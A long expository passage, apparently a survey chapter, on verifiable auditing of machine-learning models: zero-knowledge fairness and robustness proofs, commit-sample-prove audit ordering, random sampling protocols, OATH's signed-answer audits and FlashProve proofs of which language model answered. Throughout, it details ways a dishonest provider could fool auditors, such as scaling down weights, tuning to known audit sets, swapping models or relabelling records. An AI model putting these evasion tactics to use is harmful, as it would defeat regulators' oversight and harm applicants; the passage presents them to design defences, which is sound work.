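PANDA proves robustness and does not directly prove fairness. If the network receives the applicant's sex, a lender could use PANDA to show fairness by proving robustness twice, once for each value of sex, and stating the same decision in both proofs. This would also supply the check that FairProof omits.

Two further problems must be solved before PANDA can be used in a real audit. First, the version that Zhong and colleagues timed does not hide the weights, because it uses simpler forms of the underlying proofs. They expect full secrecy to slow the proofs by only a small constant factor. Second, the proof shows that the rounded calculation is correct, but Zhong and colleagues have not shown that a rounded bound always holds for the network. In their tests, rounding changed the bounds by up to 6 per cent on the digit recognisers and by almost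 13 per cent on the FairProof network, where they used coarser rounding. A competing system, Azkaban, guarantees that rounding cannot invalidate a certificate, but Zhong and colleagues report that its proofs take longer to produce and are substantially larger.

### Bounding the gap between groups

Both FairProof and PANDA certify one person's neighbourhood at a time. FairZK, the system by Zhang and colleagues, instead limits the difference between two groups, using the network's weights and two facts about each feature:

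- *δ*, the difference between the two groups' averages,
- Δ, the furthest that anyone's value lies from the average of their own group.

These could come from published census figures, or from a private dataset whose owner proves that it calculated them correctly. The resulting limit holds for every population that fits the figures. But census tables are a better source for averages than extremes, and a single very rich applicant can make Δ for income much larger.

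The simplest case is logistic regression, which uses an S-shaped curve to turn the weighted sum of the features into a probability. The curve's slope is never more than 0.25. From this, Zhang and colleagues derive

gap ≤ 0.25 × |sum of *w* × *δ*| + 0.5 × (sum of |*w*| × Δ)

where *w* is a feature's weight and both sums run over all the features. Suppose a model has two features with weights 0.4 and −0.2. The group averages differ by 0.5 and 0.1, and nobody is further than 3 and 2 from their group's average. The first term is 0.25 × |0.2 − 0.02| = 0.045, and the second is 0.5 × (1.2 + 0.4) = 0.8, so the gap is at most 0.845.

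Almost all of this comes from the second term, which would still be 0.8 if women and men had identical finances. The formula uses only averages and extremes, so it has to allow for the least favourable way people could be spread between them.

For a deep network, FairZK applies a similar formula to each layer. It multiplies the difference between the groups by the most the layer's weights could stretch any input, then adds a term for the spread of individuals. That term uses the absolute value of each weight, so effects that would cancel out in the real network add up in the bound. More layers usually make the bound looser.

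Most of the computation goes into proving how far each layer can stretch its input. That limit is calculated from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the layer's weights. An eigenvector is a direction in which a matrix only stretches or shrinks its input, and its eigenvalue is the factor. The provider calculates the eigenvectors and eigenvalues outside the proof and then proves that they fit the committed weights. It must also prove that all the eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, because otherwise it could list a small eigenvalue several times and leave out the largest. For the largest matrix tested, with 4,096 rows and columns, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this method is about a thousand times faster than calculating the eigenvalues inside the proof.

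On a laptop, FairZK took 3 milliseconds to produce a proof for a logistic regression on the Adult data and 5.7 minutes for a network with 47 million weights. Checking the larger proof took 16 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report that FairZK is four orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods for networks of that size, but they compared their own measurements with estimates made for other software. They also used the same software to implement both FairZK and the alternative of running the network on a whole dataset. In measurements on small networks, FairZK was 3 to 86 times faster.

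The derivation also has a weakness that a dishonest lender could exploit. The derivation bounds the difference between the groups' average probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the difference in approval rates. The two are equal if the lender approves people at random with the probability the model gives, but lenders normally use a cut-off. If a model gave every man a probability of 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages would differ by two percentage points, but a cut-off of 0.5 would approve all the men and none of the women.

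A lender can use this to lower its bound at will. One of the logistic regressions in the study had a real gap of 0.192 and a bound of 10.32. Dividing all its weights by 1,000 would move every probability closer to 0.5 but leave each on the same side, so the decisions and the real gap would stay the same. The bound would fall to about 0.01. The same trick works on the last layer of a deep network. If a lender uses a cut-off, a regulator should therefore not accept a low bound from FairZK as evidence about approval rates.

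### The four systems compared

The times come from different computers, so only large differences between them mean much.

| System | Property proved | Model type and size | Proof time | Verification time | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Any figure calculated from outputs on an audit set | Most model types, such as a network with 3,600 weights or a language model with 250,000 | 0.3 seconds per example for the network, 46 minutes per token for the language model | 0.02 and 2.7 seconds | Architecture, audit examples and result, plus every output in the simple version |
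| Yadav and colleagues (FairProof) | Same decision for everyone similar to one applicant | ReLU networks with 6 to 10 hidden neurons | 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per applicant, after preparation | 0.02 seconds in the later test by Zhong and colleagues | Architecture and, for the applicant, the decision, *ε* and the number of walls |
| Zhong and colleagues (PANDA) | Same answer for all inputs close to a given one | Networks with up to 2.9 million weights | About 4 to 6 minutes per input for the largest | 10 to 14 seconds | Architecture, the input and the permitted changes |
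| Zhang and colleagues (FairZK) | Limit on the difference between two groups' average probabilities | Logistic regression, and networks with up to 47 million weights | 3 to 6 milliseconds for regression, 5.7 minutes for the largest network | 1 to 2 milliseconds and 16 seconds | Architecture, summary facts about the groups and the bound |

All four are designed to hide the weights but not the architecture. A provider can disguise a network's size by adding dummy neurons and layers, but this makes the proof slower.

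### When a fair model gets no certificate

A gap between two rates can never exceed 1, so a bound above 1 rules nothing out. Zhang and colleagues calculated bounds for nine logistic regressions and nine deep networks, and every bound was above 1, with the lowest at 1.17. One of the networks had a real gap of 0.007 on the Adult data, but its bound was 54.79. If a regulator required a proven bound of at most 0.05, this network would fail along with the unfair ones, even though its real gap is far below that limit.

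Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the bound as a relative score, for instance by comparing it with those of public models with the same architecture. In their experiments, the fairer of two models of the same type trained on the same data always had the lower score. But the difference in scores is a poor measure of how much fairer one model is. Another network for the Adult data had a gap more than thirteen times as large (0.095) but a bound only 4 per cent higher (56.99). A lender can also beat any reference score by shrinking its model's weights.

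PANDA's bounds are tight enough to be useful for some models but not others. For most of the digit recognisers, CROWN certified well over 90 images out of at most 100. It certified only 54 of 100 inputs for a network that sorts medical questions by risk, and 3 of 100 for one that detects whether a robot wrote a text. The networks may have been fragile on the remaining inputs, or the bounds may have been too loose. CROWN cannot distinguish between these cases, so a missing certificate is not evidence against a model.

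A regulator that made certificates compulsory would also influence which models lenders choose. Zhang and colleagues lowered their bounds by restricting the weights during training and by hiding the features that differed most between the groups. On the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, these changes reduced the real gap of a logistic regression from 0.232 to 0.019, but its accuracy fell from 66 to 53 per cent. A lender might have to accept such a loss to get a certificate even if its original model was fair.

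For a limit on approval rates, a test is therefore more useful to the lender and the regulator than a bound. With 5,000 women and 5,000 men, the test put the population gap below 0.11 after allowing for the statistical margin, which is imprecise but far more informative than a bound of 54.79. No list of test cases can cover everyone similar to one applicant, so the lender needs a bound to guarantee anything about all of them. The regulator then needs a rule for applicants whose certificates fail, such as having a loan officer review the decision.

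## Choosing the audit data and the order of the steps

Suppose a lender proves that its network's approval gap is within five points on 10,000 audit records. Soundness guarantees only that this statement about those records is true. The margins of error that extend the result to future applicants assume that the lender fixed its network without knowing the records. If the lender knew them, the proof is still valid but the margins don't apply.

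Luck and colleagues found that a provider able to prepare for an audit could score over 99 per cent accuracy on the audit data and under 30 per cent on fresh data. They reviewed nine published designs and judged six at least partly vulnerable to this. Most of the nine either did not specify when the provider first sees the audit data or relied on the provider's own data. Adding a proof of training does not help, because the provider still chooses what to train on. Luck and colleagues also doubt that statistical tests on the training data would reliably expose a cheat.

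Regulators who use no cryptography face the same problem. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw few scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

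### Commit, sample, prove

The defence that Luck and colleagues propose is a fixed order of steps, which they call commit-sample-prove:

1. The provider commits to its model *h*.
2. The auditor draws an audit set *S* of *n* records independently from the population and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the predicate *f*(*h*, *S*) returns 1 for the committed model.

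The guarantee depends on the lender committing to a model before it sees the audit set. Suppose a bad model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking good on a random audit set. A lender that has already committed to such a model passes with that probability, but one that sees the set first can search for a bad model that happens to look good on it. About ten of every 10,000 unrelated bad models would, and a network with a few thousand adjustable weights can be configured in vastly more than 10,000 ways.

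The theorem behind the protocol uses the population property *F*, the test *f* and a second, looser population property *F̃*, which passing the test can establish. In the earlier accuracy example, *F* allows an error rate of 5 per cent, *f* allows 7 per cent and *F̃* allows 9 per cent.

The parties must know the test's false negative and false positive rates, and both must hold for every possible model. The false negative rate is the largest probability that a model with property *F* fails the test. The false positive rate is the largest probability that a model without property *F̃* passes it. In the accuracy example, each rate is at most about 0.0007.

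By the theorem, an honest provider whose model satisfies *F* fails the audit with probability at most the false negative rate. A provider whose model violates *F̃* passes with probability at most the false positive rate plus the soundness error of the proof system, whatever it tries. A model with an error rate between 5 and 9 per cent may pass or fail. The result holds for any secure commitment scheme and any suitable proof system, so an auditor can replace either without redoing the statistical analysis.

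The theorem is harder to prove because each commitment is a short string that many models match, although nobody can find two models that match the same one. Luck and colleagues handle this with a thought experiment. The provider commits to a model and completes a proof on one audit set, then is rewound to the moment after the commitment and given a different set. Knowledge soundness makes it possible to extract the model behind each successful proof. If the two models differ, the provider has opened one commitment in two ways, which the binding property rules out. If they are the same, that model has passed a test on records drawn independently of it, which a bad model rarely does.

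Unlike the soundness error, the false positive rate is not negligible. If a lender could submit 100 different bad models, each with a 0.0007 chance of passing, the probability that at least one passed would be almost 7 per cent. An auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts, or use a larger audit set if it expects many.

### Which earlier designs this repairs

Proofs of accuracy are the easiest to repair. The 2020 proof for secret decision trees, zkCNN (a 2021 proof system for image-recognition networks) and ezDPS (a 2023 system for classifiers that first compress their input) can each serve as the third step without any change to their cryptography. All three papers suggest that providers could prove accuracy on public datasets. The auditor only has to replace the public dataset with records it draws after the commitment.

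A 2022 design by Kang and colleagues already used the right order. The provider commits to its model, the customer commits to a test set, and both put money into escrow. The customer reveals the test set only after these steps. If the provider cannot prove the promised accuracy, it loses its deposit. Otherwise, the customer pays for the service. The theorem adds what a pass implies for data outside the test set, which Kang and colleagues did not work out.

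Fairness designs vary more. FairProof is unaffected because it certifies one applicant at a time and needs no audit set. Confidential-PROFITT might be repairable by running it on the auditor's records, though nobody has shown this yet. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) is a harder case. It aims to spare platforms from having to answer an auditor's queries and to correct for the auditor's ignorance of the platform's users. In one version, the provider uses part of its internal data to generate similar artificial records, then sends these to the auditor with the model's predictions. Nothing proves that the predictions came from the model. Luck and colleagues point out that adding such proofs would not be enough, because the provider would still know and influence the records on which it is tested.

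Private training, which Confidential-DPproof certifies, does not fit the protocol. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure and the provider's own records, so the auditor cannot test it by drawing a set of new applicants. The auditor could try to identify training records from the model's behaviour, but such tests often take a lot of computation and are hard to turn into a predicate with known error rates.

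The remaining option is to control what goes into the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their record with a separate key, and that the provider prove that every training record has a valid signature from a different person. This would prevent one customer's record from being counted several times. The researchers have not built an efficient version or shown that it stops other ways of tampering with the data. Someone would also have to ensure that each customer has only one key and that the lender cannot create keys for nonexistent customers.

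### Letting neither side choose

Commit-sample-prove protects the auditor from the provider but assumes that the auditor draws the records honestly. An auditor that wanted a lender to fail could pick applicants on whom the model does badly. AudiFair, by Masserova and colleagues, adds a coin toss to the commitment and the proof so that neither side can manipulate the test data.

The coin toss can work like the joint seed in Confidential-DPproof. Once the lender has committed to its model, it commits to a random string *a*, the regulator replies with its own string *b*, and the seed is *a* ⊕ *b*. Here the lender also opens *a*, so the regulator knows the seed too. But the lender learns the seed first and could try out its model before deciding whether to open *a*, so the regulator has to treat a refusal to open *a* as a failed audit.

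A public program called a generator can then produce the audit set from the seed by turning random numbers into records. A simple generator might draw an age from a table of frequencies, then an income from the table for that age, and so on until the record is complete. Anyone with the seed can rerun the generator and check that it produces the same records.

AudiFair certifies a model before deployment, using generated records instead of data from real users. Masserova and colleagues tested it on decision trees, XGBoost models and neural networks. With 100 trees and 10,000 records, a proof takes 42 seconds to produce and 2 seconds to check. A lender could therefore repeat the audit every time it retrains its model, if the generated records are good enough.

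A regulator that wants real records can draw them at random from an existing file, such as a credit bureau's. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents a protocol for this called NoCherry. The holder of the file commits to a hash of every record and registers the commitment with several independent servers. The protocol then chooses the sample using a randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds. The number published two rounds after the holder signs the commitment determines which records the holder must reveal. Anyone can later check that the holder revealed the right records, and a missing record counts as a failure. Preparing the commitment for 100,000 records takes 0.2 seconds.

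A holder could still cheat by registering the same records several times and showing only the most favourable draw. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are flawed and the beacon selects 100. A single draw misses all ten with a probability of 0.35, but with five draws, the probability that at least one misses them all is 0.88. In NoCherry, the parties agree on a name for the audit in advance, and a server accepts only one commitment under each name. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers which commitment they hold, so the holder cannot abandon a bad draw and claim it never took place. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest, but a technical fault at one server can cause an honest holder to fail the audit.

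The protocol shows that the sample is a random part of the committed file. It does not show that the file is complete, so a lender drawing on its own applications could leave some out before committing. The lender would also already know the records, and if it knew them before it fixed its model, a random sample supports conclusions about the file but not about future applicants. To support conclusions about future applicants, the lender has to commit to its model first, and the file has to contain records it has not seen, such as applications that arrive afterwards.

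### How realistic generated records are

A proof on generated records certifies how the model treats generated people. Couteau and colleagues state that it applies to the real population only if the distributions of generated and real records are close, which their protocols do not check. Their measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.02, the overall approval rate among generated applicants is within two percentage points of the rate among real applicants.

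The error in the gap between two groups can be larger, because the whole error may fall in one group. A distance of 0.02 can change the gap by four percentage points if women and men are equally numerous, and by 40 if women make up only 5 per cent of applicants. Generators also tend to be least accurate where real data are sparse, so their output may be least accurate for the groups that most need protection.

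A generator built from real customers' records can also compromise those customers' privacy. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generators with a differential privacy guarantee and compares fairness measures on real and synthetic versions of the Adult, COMPAS and Diabetes datasets. The noise added for privacy is another source of error, again mostly for small groups, since an error of 10 people is 0.2% of a count of 5,000 but 20% of a count of 50.

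Before relying on a generator, a regulator could make a similar comparison by measuring the approval gaps of a few of its own models on a real sample and on generated records. The difference gives some idea of the error, though flaws in the generator may affect the lender's model without affecting the regulator's. A fresh seed keeps the lender from knowing the records in advance, but it does not solve this problem, because the lender can still study the public generator and learn what its records look like.

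Generated records are better suited to auditing demographic parity, which doesn't require outcomes, than accuracy or equalized odds, which do. A generated applicant's only outcome is the generator's prediction. If a lender's model predicts repayment better than the generator does, the audit would still count every disagreement between them as an error by the lender's model.

### How much work the auditor can save

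Collecting a record and evaluating the model on it require separate work. Running a small credit model takes almost no time, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful may require a trained person. Couteau and colleagues study how much of the evaluation an auditor can leave to a provider it does not trust.

Suppose a provider claims that its model is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The auditor wants to accept if the true rate is within one point of the claim and reject if it is more than six points away. The difference between these two distances, here *g* = 0.05, determines the work. The simplest protocol has four steps:

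1. The auditor draws 8 ln(2/*α*)/*g*² fresh records and sends them to the provider. With *α* = 0.001, that is 24,323 records.
2. The provider reports for each record whether the model got it right.
3. The auditor checks that the reported error rate is within 3.5 points of the claim.
4. It then picks 550 of the records at random, evaluates the model on them itself, and rejects if any result differs from the report.

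If the true rate is more than six points from the claim, the sample will almost certainly be at least 4.75 points from it. To bring the reported rate within 3.5 points, the provider has to misreport more than 1.25 per cent of the records. The chance that 550 random checks miss all the misreported records is less than one in 1,000. The auditor therefore evaluates 550 records instead of 24,323. In general, it needs about 1/*g*² records but only about 1/*g* evaluations. Couteau and colleagues also give a protocol in which the provider sends a total instead of every result, which reduces the data exchanged.

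They prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer records, however many messages the parties exchange. A dishonest provider can behave exactly as an honest one would if the claim were true, so the auditor can detect the difference only from its own records. The proof assumes that the rates are not close to 0 or 1, so it does not cover a claim that a chatbot never gives harmful answers, which takes far fewer records to check. If none of 691 sampled answers is harmful, the auditor can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 1 per cent.

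When people judge the answers, the provider's and the auditor's judges will sometimes disagree, and the fourth step would then reject an honest provider. Couteau and colleagues have a version that tolerates these disagreements as long as the average disagreement is less than half of *g*, although the work grows quickly near that limit. With *g* = 0.05, the judges must disagree on less than 2.5 per cent of yes-or-no questions.

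These protocols assume that the model is fixed and that the auditor can query it. If the model is secret, the provider could first commit to it and then answer each of the 550 checks with a proof of inference. At the 0.3 seconds per proof that South and colleagues measured for a small network, this would take under three minutes, compared with two hours for all 24,323 records. The auditor would still learn from the provider's reports where the model makes mistakes, so this combination would reveal more than a zero-knowledge proof of the error rate alone. Couteau and colleagues consider linking their protocols to work on providers that change their models one of the most important next steps.

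A public generator reduces the auditor's work further. The parties can describe the whole audit set by a short seed, and the auditor generates only the records it wants to check, again about 1/*g* of them. Using generated records instead of real ones therefore saves the auditor most of the work of collecting data, but it supports a weaker conclusion about real people.

### When an audit set can serve again

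Several auditors can use the same audit set to check the same committed model. Couteau and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the parties first fix the model, the generator and the criteria, and a public random value, such as the result of a named lottery draw, then determines the records. The provider evaluates its model on these records once, and any number of auditors can check its claims with about 1/*g* evaluations each. Each auditor must still make its own random choice of which results to check and keep it secret, because a provider that knew the choice could misreport the other results.

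One audit set can also serve several providers, as long as they all commit before any of them sees it. A regulator could set a deadline for twenty lenders to submit their commitments, then send them all the same 10,000 records. The theorem applies to each lender separately.

The auditor cannot reuse the audit set for the next model, because a lender that has seen the records may take them into account when it retrains. Hiding which records are in the audit set can delay this. In R²esPIR, by Godinot and colleagues, the provider must label a large candidate set, and the auditor uses private information retrieval to fetch the labels for a hidden audit set within it. This technique lets the auditor read entries in a database without the database's owner learning which ones.

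R²esPIR addresses false answers from a provider that gives no proofs. In an ordinary audit with 200 women and 200 men, the provider can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing two answers. If the auditor already knows the model's true answers for 20 of the 400 records, it has about a 10 per cent chance of noticing. R²esPIR hides which candidate records count, so the provider has to falsify many more answers across the candidate set, which makes detection more likely. The provider still sees every candidate, so the auditor cannot reuse the same ones indefinitely. Secure multiparty computation could hide the records completely but would need more computing resources.

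### Rules for an auditor

An auditor should not certify a model on a public benchmark. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* shows that a platform could easily fool a regulator whose knowledge of the task comes from a public dataset. Researchers timed many of the proof systems for models on public datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, which is reasonable for measuring speed. A lender's certificate on the same data would mean little.

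Once a provider has seen an audit set, the auditor should not use that set to test any model the provider had not already committed to. If a lender fails, adjusts its model and applies again, the auditor should use a new set. The auditor should also keep a record of failed and abandoned attempts, because a pass on the twentieth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

The auditor therefore needs a regular supply of new records. If a lender retrains its model every month and the auditor tests it on 10,000 new records each time, the audits use 120,000 records a year. To test demographic parity, the auditor can use recent applications whose outcomes are not yet known. Testing accuracy requires loans that have run long enough to show who repaid, which can take years. These older records still count as new if they come from a source the lender has never had access to. A regulator that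 cannot get enough new records can instead check the model's decisions on real applicants after deployment, as *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* proposes.

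## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

A lender whose model has passed an audit could still use a different one to decide real applications. It might prefer a more profitable model that would have failed the audit, or its engineers might install a new version without thinking about the certificate. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the platform changed its algorithm without notice. Companies that offer language models can also switch models. A service that sends questions to several models could use a cheaper one than it advertises, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that customers cannot reliably detect this from the replies.

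### A proof with every answer

The most direct safeguard is for the lender to send each applicant a proof of inference with the decision. The applicant or her software checks that the proof refers to the certified commitment, her application and the decision she received. She must get the commitment from the regulator, because a lender could give two applicants commitments to different models, each with a valid proof.

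The commitment has to cover everything that turns an application into a decision. If it covers only the part that calculates a score, the lender can set a higher cut-off for women without invalidating any proof.

Two certified models can be unfair when used together. Suppose a lender has a model A that approves 70 per cent of both women and men, and a model B that approves 50 per cent of each. If the lender uses A for 80 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, and B for everyone else, it approves 66 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women. Every applicant still gets a valid proof from a certified model. The regulator should therefore certify only one model at a time, or require the lender to include the rule for assigning applicants in the committed program.

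Proving every answer is practical for a very small network. South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per proof for a network with 3,600 weights. Larger networks take much longer. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports about nine minutes per answer for ResNet-101, an image network with 42.5 million weights, using a fast proof system called Mystique. FairProof's certificates took minutes even for tiny networks.

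### OATH: signed answers first, proofs later

OATH, the system presented in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, does not make applicants wait for a proof. The lender and the applicant record each decision in a form neither can alter, and the lender later proves facts about a random sample of those records.

Before taking applications, the lender commits to its model and a set of past records, and proves that the gap in approval rates between groups on those records is within the limit. It may use a different cut-off for each group to meet the limit. The lender chooses the records, so this test means little by itself, but the later audit repeats it on real applications.

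The service phase then works as follows for each applicant:

1. The applicant and the lender jointly generate a random string *r*.
2. The applicant sends her application *q*, with her digital signature on *q* and *r*.
3. The lender checks the signature, runs the model, and returns the decision *o* with its own signature on *q*, *r* and *o*.
4. The applicant checks the lender's signature and sends the regulator a hash of *q*, *r* and *o*.

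The hash acts as a commitment to the record, and each side holds the other's signature. If a refused applicant sends a false hash to make the lender look dishonest, the lender can show the regulator what she signed, and she can show what the lender signed if it changes its records. The regulator doesn't have to be online, because applicants can post their hashes to a web server.

At the end of the month, say, the lender and the regulator carry out the audit without the applicants:

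1. The lender commits to its full list of applications and decisions.
2. It proves that the approval rates on this list differ by no more than the limit.
3. The regulator's random numbers select an equal number of records from each group.
4. For each selected record, the lender proves that the certified model gives the recorded decision, and that the record matches the applicant's hash.

The second step detects an unfair model even if the lender never switched models. The fourth step detects a lender that used another model or changed its records.

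### How many answers to check

The odds are the same as for random checks of training steps. If 1 per cent of a lender's answers came from the wrong model, 500 random checks would all miss them with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. The total number of answers hardly affects this probability, which is 0.6 per cent for 10,000 answers and 0.7 per cent for a million. The lender still has to commit to every record and count it, but that takes little computation per record.

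OATH's guarantee is about the gap in approval rates. To shift the measured gap by *ε*, a lender has to alter some share of the decisions in each group, and the two shares must add up to at least *ε*. In one of the groups, it must therefore alter at least *ε*/2. If the audit checks *ν* records from each group, then

Pr(the lender escapes) ≤ (1 − *ε*/2)^*ν*

Franzese and colleagues chose 3,800 records per group, or 7,600 in total. With that many, a lender that hid one percentage point of unfairness would escape detection about five times in a billion. The probability rises to 0.007 per cent for half a point and 0.9 per cent for a quarter of a point. With only 1,000 records per group, a lender hiding a full point would escape detection 0.7 per cent of the time.

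This is much more precise than testing the model on an audit set. With 5,000 applicants per group, such a test had a margin of 5.8 percentage points at 99.9 per cent confidence. With 3,800 checks per group, OATH's margin at the same confidence is below 0.4 points. The lender counts every real decision, so the regulator only has to look for altered records, not estimate approval rates. A single mismatch exposes the lender. But the result describes the past month's applicants, and next month's may differ.

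The formula assumes that the lender alters decisions, but altering group labels can be harder to detect when one group is small. Suppose a million people apply, including 10,000 from a minority, and the lender approves 60 per cent of the majority and 50 per cent of the minority. If it records 910 refused minority applicants as members of the majority, the minority's approval rate appears to be 55 per cent, and the lender appears to meet a five-point limit on the gap between the groups. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the majority's records are false, so 3,800 checks would miss them all about 3 per cent of the time, far more often than the formula allows. Checking about 7,500 majority records would reduce this to 0.1 per cent.

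Random checks also give any one applicant little protection. If the two groups are equally large and a million people apply, the audit examines fewer than 1 per cent of the decisions, so the lender could use a harsher model for a few people it dislikes with almost no risk of being caught. A regulator could prevent this by letting any refused applicant demand a proof of inference for her own case. The lender has already signed its answer to her, so it cannot change the decision afterwards.

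Franzese and colleagues assume that the lender, the regulator and the applicants do not collude, that applicants give truthful information, and that nobody can create fake applicants. Without the last assumption, a lender that approves 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women could halve the gap in approval rates by inventing about 1,100 women with excellent finances, whom its certified model would approve. Applications taken outside the system, for instance by telephone, leave no hash, so the audit does not cover them.

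### What OATH costs

Franzese and colleagues ran all the parties on one laptop, using logistic regression and five common fairness datasets. The service phase took 0.22 to 0.25 seconds per applicant. This time does not depend on the model, because it is mostly spent passing messages. The first test took between 10 seconds and about two and a half minutes, depending on the number of past records. The audit of 7,600 records took about 83 minutes, most of it spent proving that the records matched the hashes.

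The researchers estimated the times for larger networks from Mystique's published performance. The table converts their estimates into total computing time for a million answers and excludes the quarter of a second that each customer waits.

| Network | Weights | Proof with every answer | OATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 62,000 | 68 days | 1.4 days |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 10.6 years | 71 days |
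| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 17 years | 112 days |

More than half of OATH's time in these estimates goes into the first test, which uses 10,358 past records. A company could shorten this test by using fewer records, since the later audit covers the real decisions. Even then, a monthly audit of the largest network would need several computers working in parallel. Computing time is not an obstacle for the small models that lenders typically use.

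### FlashProve: proofs of inference for language models

In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which language model produced a reply. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and can then issue a short non-interactive proof for each reply without revealing the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, and the proof has to cover only those. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine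 seconds.

That speed requires proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. A request proved alone takes about a minute, at the 17 tokens per second that Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The provider generates the proof after the reply, so the customer can read the reply while the proof is being made.

The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, while the text itself is only a few kilobytes. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary computer is enough. Producing it takes the provider roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The prototype accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is too few for many uses, such as questions about a long document.

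Few providers would accept that much extra computation for every reply, but they could combine FlashProve with OATH's approach by signing all replies and later proving a random one in 1,000. This would add 7 to 9.5 per cent to GPU time. For 500,000 replies, it would mean 500 checks, which would give a more than 99 per cent chance of catching a provider that used another model for 1 per cent of its replies. The provider must not know in advance which replies the auditor will select.

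### What the Lean proofs cover

An error in the program that checks a system's proofs could let a false proof through. Anthropic used Claude, its own AI model, to help build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, explains how far these guarantees extend.

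The Lean proofs establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. FlashProve includes two programs for checking a proof. The team proved that the slower one, written in Lean, accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster one, written in C++, is meant for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the faster one is correct but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and someone still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they express the intended guarantees.

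No part of the program that produces the proofs has been formally verified. An error in it could not make a sound checker accept a false statement, but such an error could leak information about the weights, so the risk falls mainly on the provider.

### Which model answered, and whether it is fair

FlashProve proves which model produced an output, but not whether that model is fair. If an auditor has separately tested the model behind the same commitment for fairness, FlashProve's proofs show that the test results apply to the model customers are using.

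Participants in a workshop on AI verification gave this use considerable attention. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could use such a proof to check whether a company is still running the version that outsiders evaluated or a modified one to which the results no longer apply. AI companies also have reason to want these proofs, which could reveal tampering by an insider.

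Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". Dmytro Syzov (2026) adds in a Ukrainian report on the release that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

An auditor who can obtain the weights can more simply run the model again and compare the replies. But running a language model twice often gives slightly different results because of rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues therefore developed Token-DiFR, which measures how far a provider's tokens diverge from the predictions of a trusted copy, so that the auditor can tell harmless variation from a real problem. It suits a company checking its own servers, or a customer who rents computers to run a public model. A lender that keeps its model secret from the regulator cannot use Token-DiFR, but it could use secure hardware, which can also attest which program is running.

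### Hiding the questions that count

All these methods require a provider that can build a proof system or is willing to share its weights. Many regulators can order a company to answer test questions but not much more. Godinot and colleagues designed R²esPIR for these regulators. It hides the audit set among a larger set of candidates.

If the gap between groups exceeds the audit's limit, a company that knows the questions must falsify answers to pass. It must falsify at least as many as the excess multiplied by the size of the smaller group. If the smaller group is 100 women, one false answer can hide one percentage point of the gap.

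The auditor's defence is to include some *canaries*, cases for which it already knows how the company's public service responds, perhaps because it applied as an ordinary customer. If the company falsifies *m* of *n* answers, the auditor has *k* canaries, and *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a given canary, then

Pr(detection) = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

R²esPIR raises *m*. Suppose the audit set has 2,000 women and 2,000 men, the largest gap allowed between them is five percentage points, and the company's model has a gap of six. If the company knows the audit set, it can pass by changing 20 answers, and 100 canaries it doesn't recognise have a 39 per cent chance of catching it.

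Suppose the auditor instead hides the same 4,000 cases among 20,000 candidates. The company can lower the gap across all the candidates, but it doesn't know which ones will count, and the gap in the hidden set could be higher by chance. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it must bring the overall gap down to about 2.7 points, which by a normal approximation means changing about 330 answers. False answers then make up 1.65 per cent of the total instead of 0.5 per cent, and the 100 canaries have an 81 per cent chance of catching the company.

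The auditor collects the hidden answers using private information retrieval, so the company doesn't learn which ones the auditor chose. Suppose the company's answers for five candidates are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts each number in the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and sends the encrypted list to the company. The encryption lets the company multiply each number by the corresponding answer and add the results without decrypting anything. The auditor then decrypts the total, which is 1, the third answer.

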